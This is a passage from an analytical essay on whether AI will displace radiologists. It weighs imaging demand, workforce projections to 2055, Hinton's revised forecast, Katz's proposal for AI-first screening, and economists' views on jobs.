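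It is less clear that elastic demand explains the growth since 2016. Doctors may order more scans because scans have become quicker, or for reasons unrelated to price. In England, the number of CT scans ordered from emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while the number of visits per head hardly changed. The College attributes the growth in imaging to an ageing population, new clinical guidelines, screening programmes and doctors who are less willing to take risks. Reports were often late throughout the period, so patients were not getting a cheaper service in Mousa's sense. The growth still protected radiologists' jobs, but it is weak evidence about whether a large saving from AI would create enough new work to offset that saving.

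AI does create some demand by speeding up scanners. Among British departments that use AI to acquire images, more report an increase in radiologists' workload as a result than a decrease, perhaps because they can scan more patients.

A cheaper reading also lowers the price of a scan by a smaller percentage, because the hospital still has to pay for the machine and the technologist. If radiologists' time were 30% of the cost and AI cut that time by 18%, the scan would cost about 5% less. Doctors would then have to order roughly 4% more scans for every 1% drop in price to keep radiologists fully occupied. Shorter waits could increase demand more than lower prices would, as they may have done after radiology moved from film to digital images.

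### Projections to 2055

The longest forecasts come from the research institute of the American College of Radiology. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* projects that the number of radiologists will rise from 37,482 in 2023 to 47,119 in 2055 if the number of training posts stays fixed after 2024, or to 52,591 if it keeps growing. *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055* projects 17% to 27% more imaging over the same period, depending on the type of scan. According to the American College of Radiology, the share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. If they keep leaving at the rates seen since the pandemic and training posts do not increase, the workforce will grow by only about 21%, and the shortage will neither close nor get much worse.

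Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* reports that radiologists doubted anyone can see 30 years ahead. Their doubt is reasonable, because the demand projection assumes that recent trends in the use of imaging stop and that only the size, age and insurance of the population change. Caseloads have already risen about as much in seven years as they would in 32 under that projection. But the projections would overstate the need for radiologists if AI saved a lot of their time. If AI halved reading time and reading were 36% of the job, the work expected in 2055, including the extra imaging, would take about as many hours as radiologists worked in 2023, and there would be a fifth more radiologists to do it. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) reports that the official American projection, which covers only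 ten years, is for radiology jobs to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

### Hinton's revision

In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had been wrong about the timing of his prediction but not about the direction. His new forecast, as quoted by AuntMinnie, is that AI and radiologists together will interpret most medical images, which will make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

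Hinton's new forecast changes the radiologist's role as well as the date. In 2016 he expected software to do better than radiologists and saw no need to train more of them, whereas he now expects a radiologist to take part in most readings. His defence holds for the claim that software would keep getting better at images, which it has, but not for his advice on training, because the new forecast still depends on trained radiologists.

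The new forecast has no deadline. Evidence from breast screening, where radiologists using AI found more cancers, supports its claim about accuracy, but AI's predictions did not improve accuracy on average for the 227 radiologists in Agarwal's experiment. Greater efficiency could shorten queues or reduce the number of jobs, depending on how many scans doctors order.

### Katz's proposal and the replies

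Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said at the forum on 25 March 2026 that hospitals could "replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they took on the regulations. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system* describes his plan for AI to read mammograms and X-rays first and for radiologists to check only the ones it found abnormal. Katz expected major savings and better access to breast screening. Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital group with little money to spare, called the idea a "game-changer". David Lubarsky of Westchester supported it, claiming that AI is almost never wrong about the mammograms it clears.

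Mohammed Suhail, the San Diego radiologist who predicted immediate deaths, also accused hospital managers of being easy targets for AI companies and happy to cut costs at patients' expense. The reply from Jack Brunner, head of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, was more useful because it addressed the finances. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports his talk to the American Roentgen Ray Society in April. The county's system has a $9.2 billion annual budget and expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years. Radiologists account for less than 1% of the budget, or under $92 million, so replacing all of them would close less than 8% of the gap, before counting the cost of the software.

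These figures support Brunner's conclusion that AI was unlikely to rescue the system's finances. But tens of millions of dollars would matter to a hospital like Scott's, and Katz's argument about access doesn't depend on savings.

Two other obstacles seem more serious. Even if New York State changed its rules as Katz asked, Medicare and Medicaid would still pay only for scans with a physician's final reading, and public hospitals treat many patients on these programmes. His plan also covers the scans that are quicker to read. In Britain, complex scans are 28% of the total. If each took five times as long to read as a simple one, the other 72% would take only about a third of the reading time. AI would clear just the normal scans among them, so the saving would be smaller still. Hospitals could reduce their need for radiologists this way, especially in breast screening, but "a great deal"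 is an exaggeration as long as people have to read the CT and MRI scans.

### Company leaders and economists

By early 2026 radiology had become a standard example in arguments about AI and jobs. Executives mentioned it several times at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, and it also appeared in a White House paper on AI and the economy. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that people who predicted the end of the profession had confused one task, reading scans, with the whole job. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, was more careful, saying "Maybe it will eventually, but not in the last five years."

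Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in a podcast interview that AI had taken over the core of radiologists' work and left them more time for the human side. Radiologists objected strongly, and the evidence in 2026 supports them, since doctors still do nearly all the readings. Huang and Amodei both run companies that benefit when people believe AI is powerful but leaves workers better off, and radiology suits that message.

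Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, estimates that the number of American radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. He thinks doctors expand their other tasks when a machine takes one over, just as accountants moved into advisory work after spreadsheets took over their routine sums. In his view, the job will not disappear until AI can do all of it. He may well be right, but a job can survive with far fewer people in it, as the row for remote readers shows. Herpfer's optimism is also limited to the medium run and assumes no artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do more or less any mental task.

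Gans draws a bolder conclusion by comparing radiologists to the canaries that miners took underground to detect gas. A canary may die of something else, but a live one shows that the air is safe. Radiologists were among the workers most exposed to AI and they are thriving, so Gans argues that other workers should worry less. This holds only if other workers are in a similar position. Radiologists were protected by a licence, a payment rule that requires their signature, and ten years in which most programs could look for only one disease. The reader who questioned Mousa's figure noted that software developers have no such protection. Radiologists also prospered alongside the software of 2016 to 2025, which is weaker evidence about the effects of models that can draft a whole report.

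Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, worries that if AI becomes good enough, hospitals may be tempted to give a specialist radiologist's work to a primary care doctor, or a doctor's work to a nurse, and rely on the software to make up for the difference in expertise. Chen thinks this might be acceptable for some conditions but not for most that radiologists look for, such as cancer and dangerous infections, because much of the software's apparent accuracy comes from the expert who checks it.
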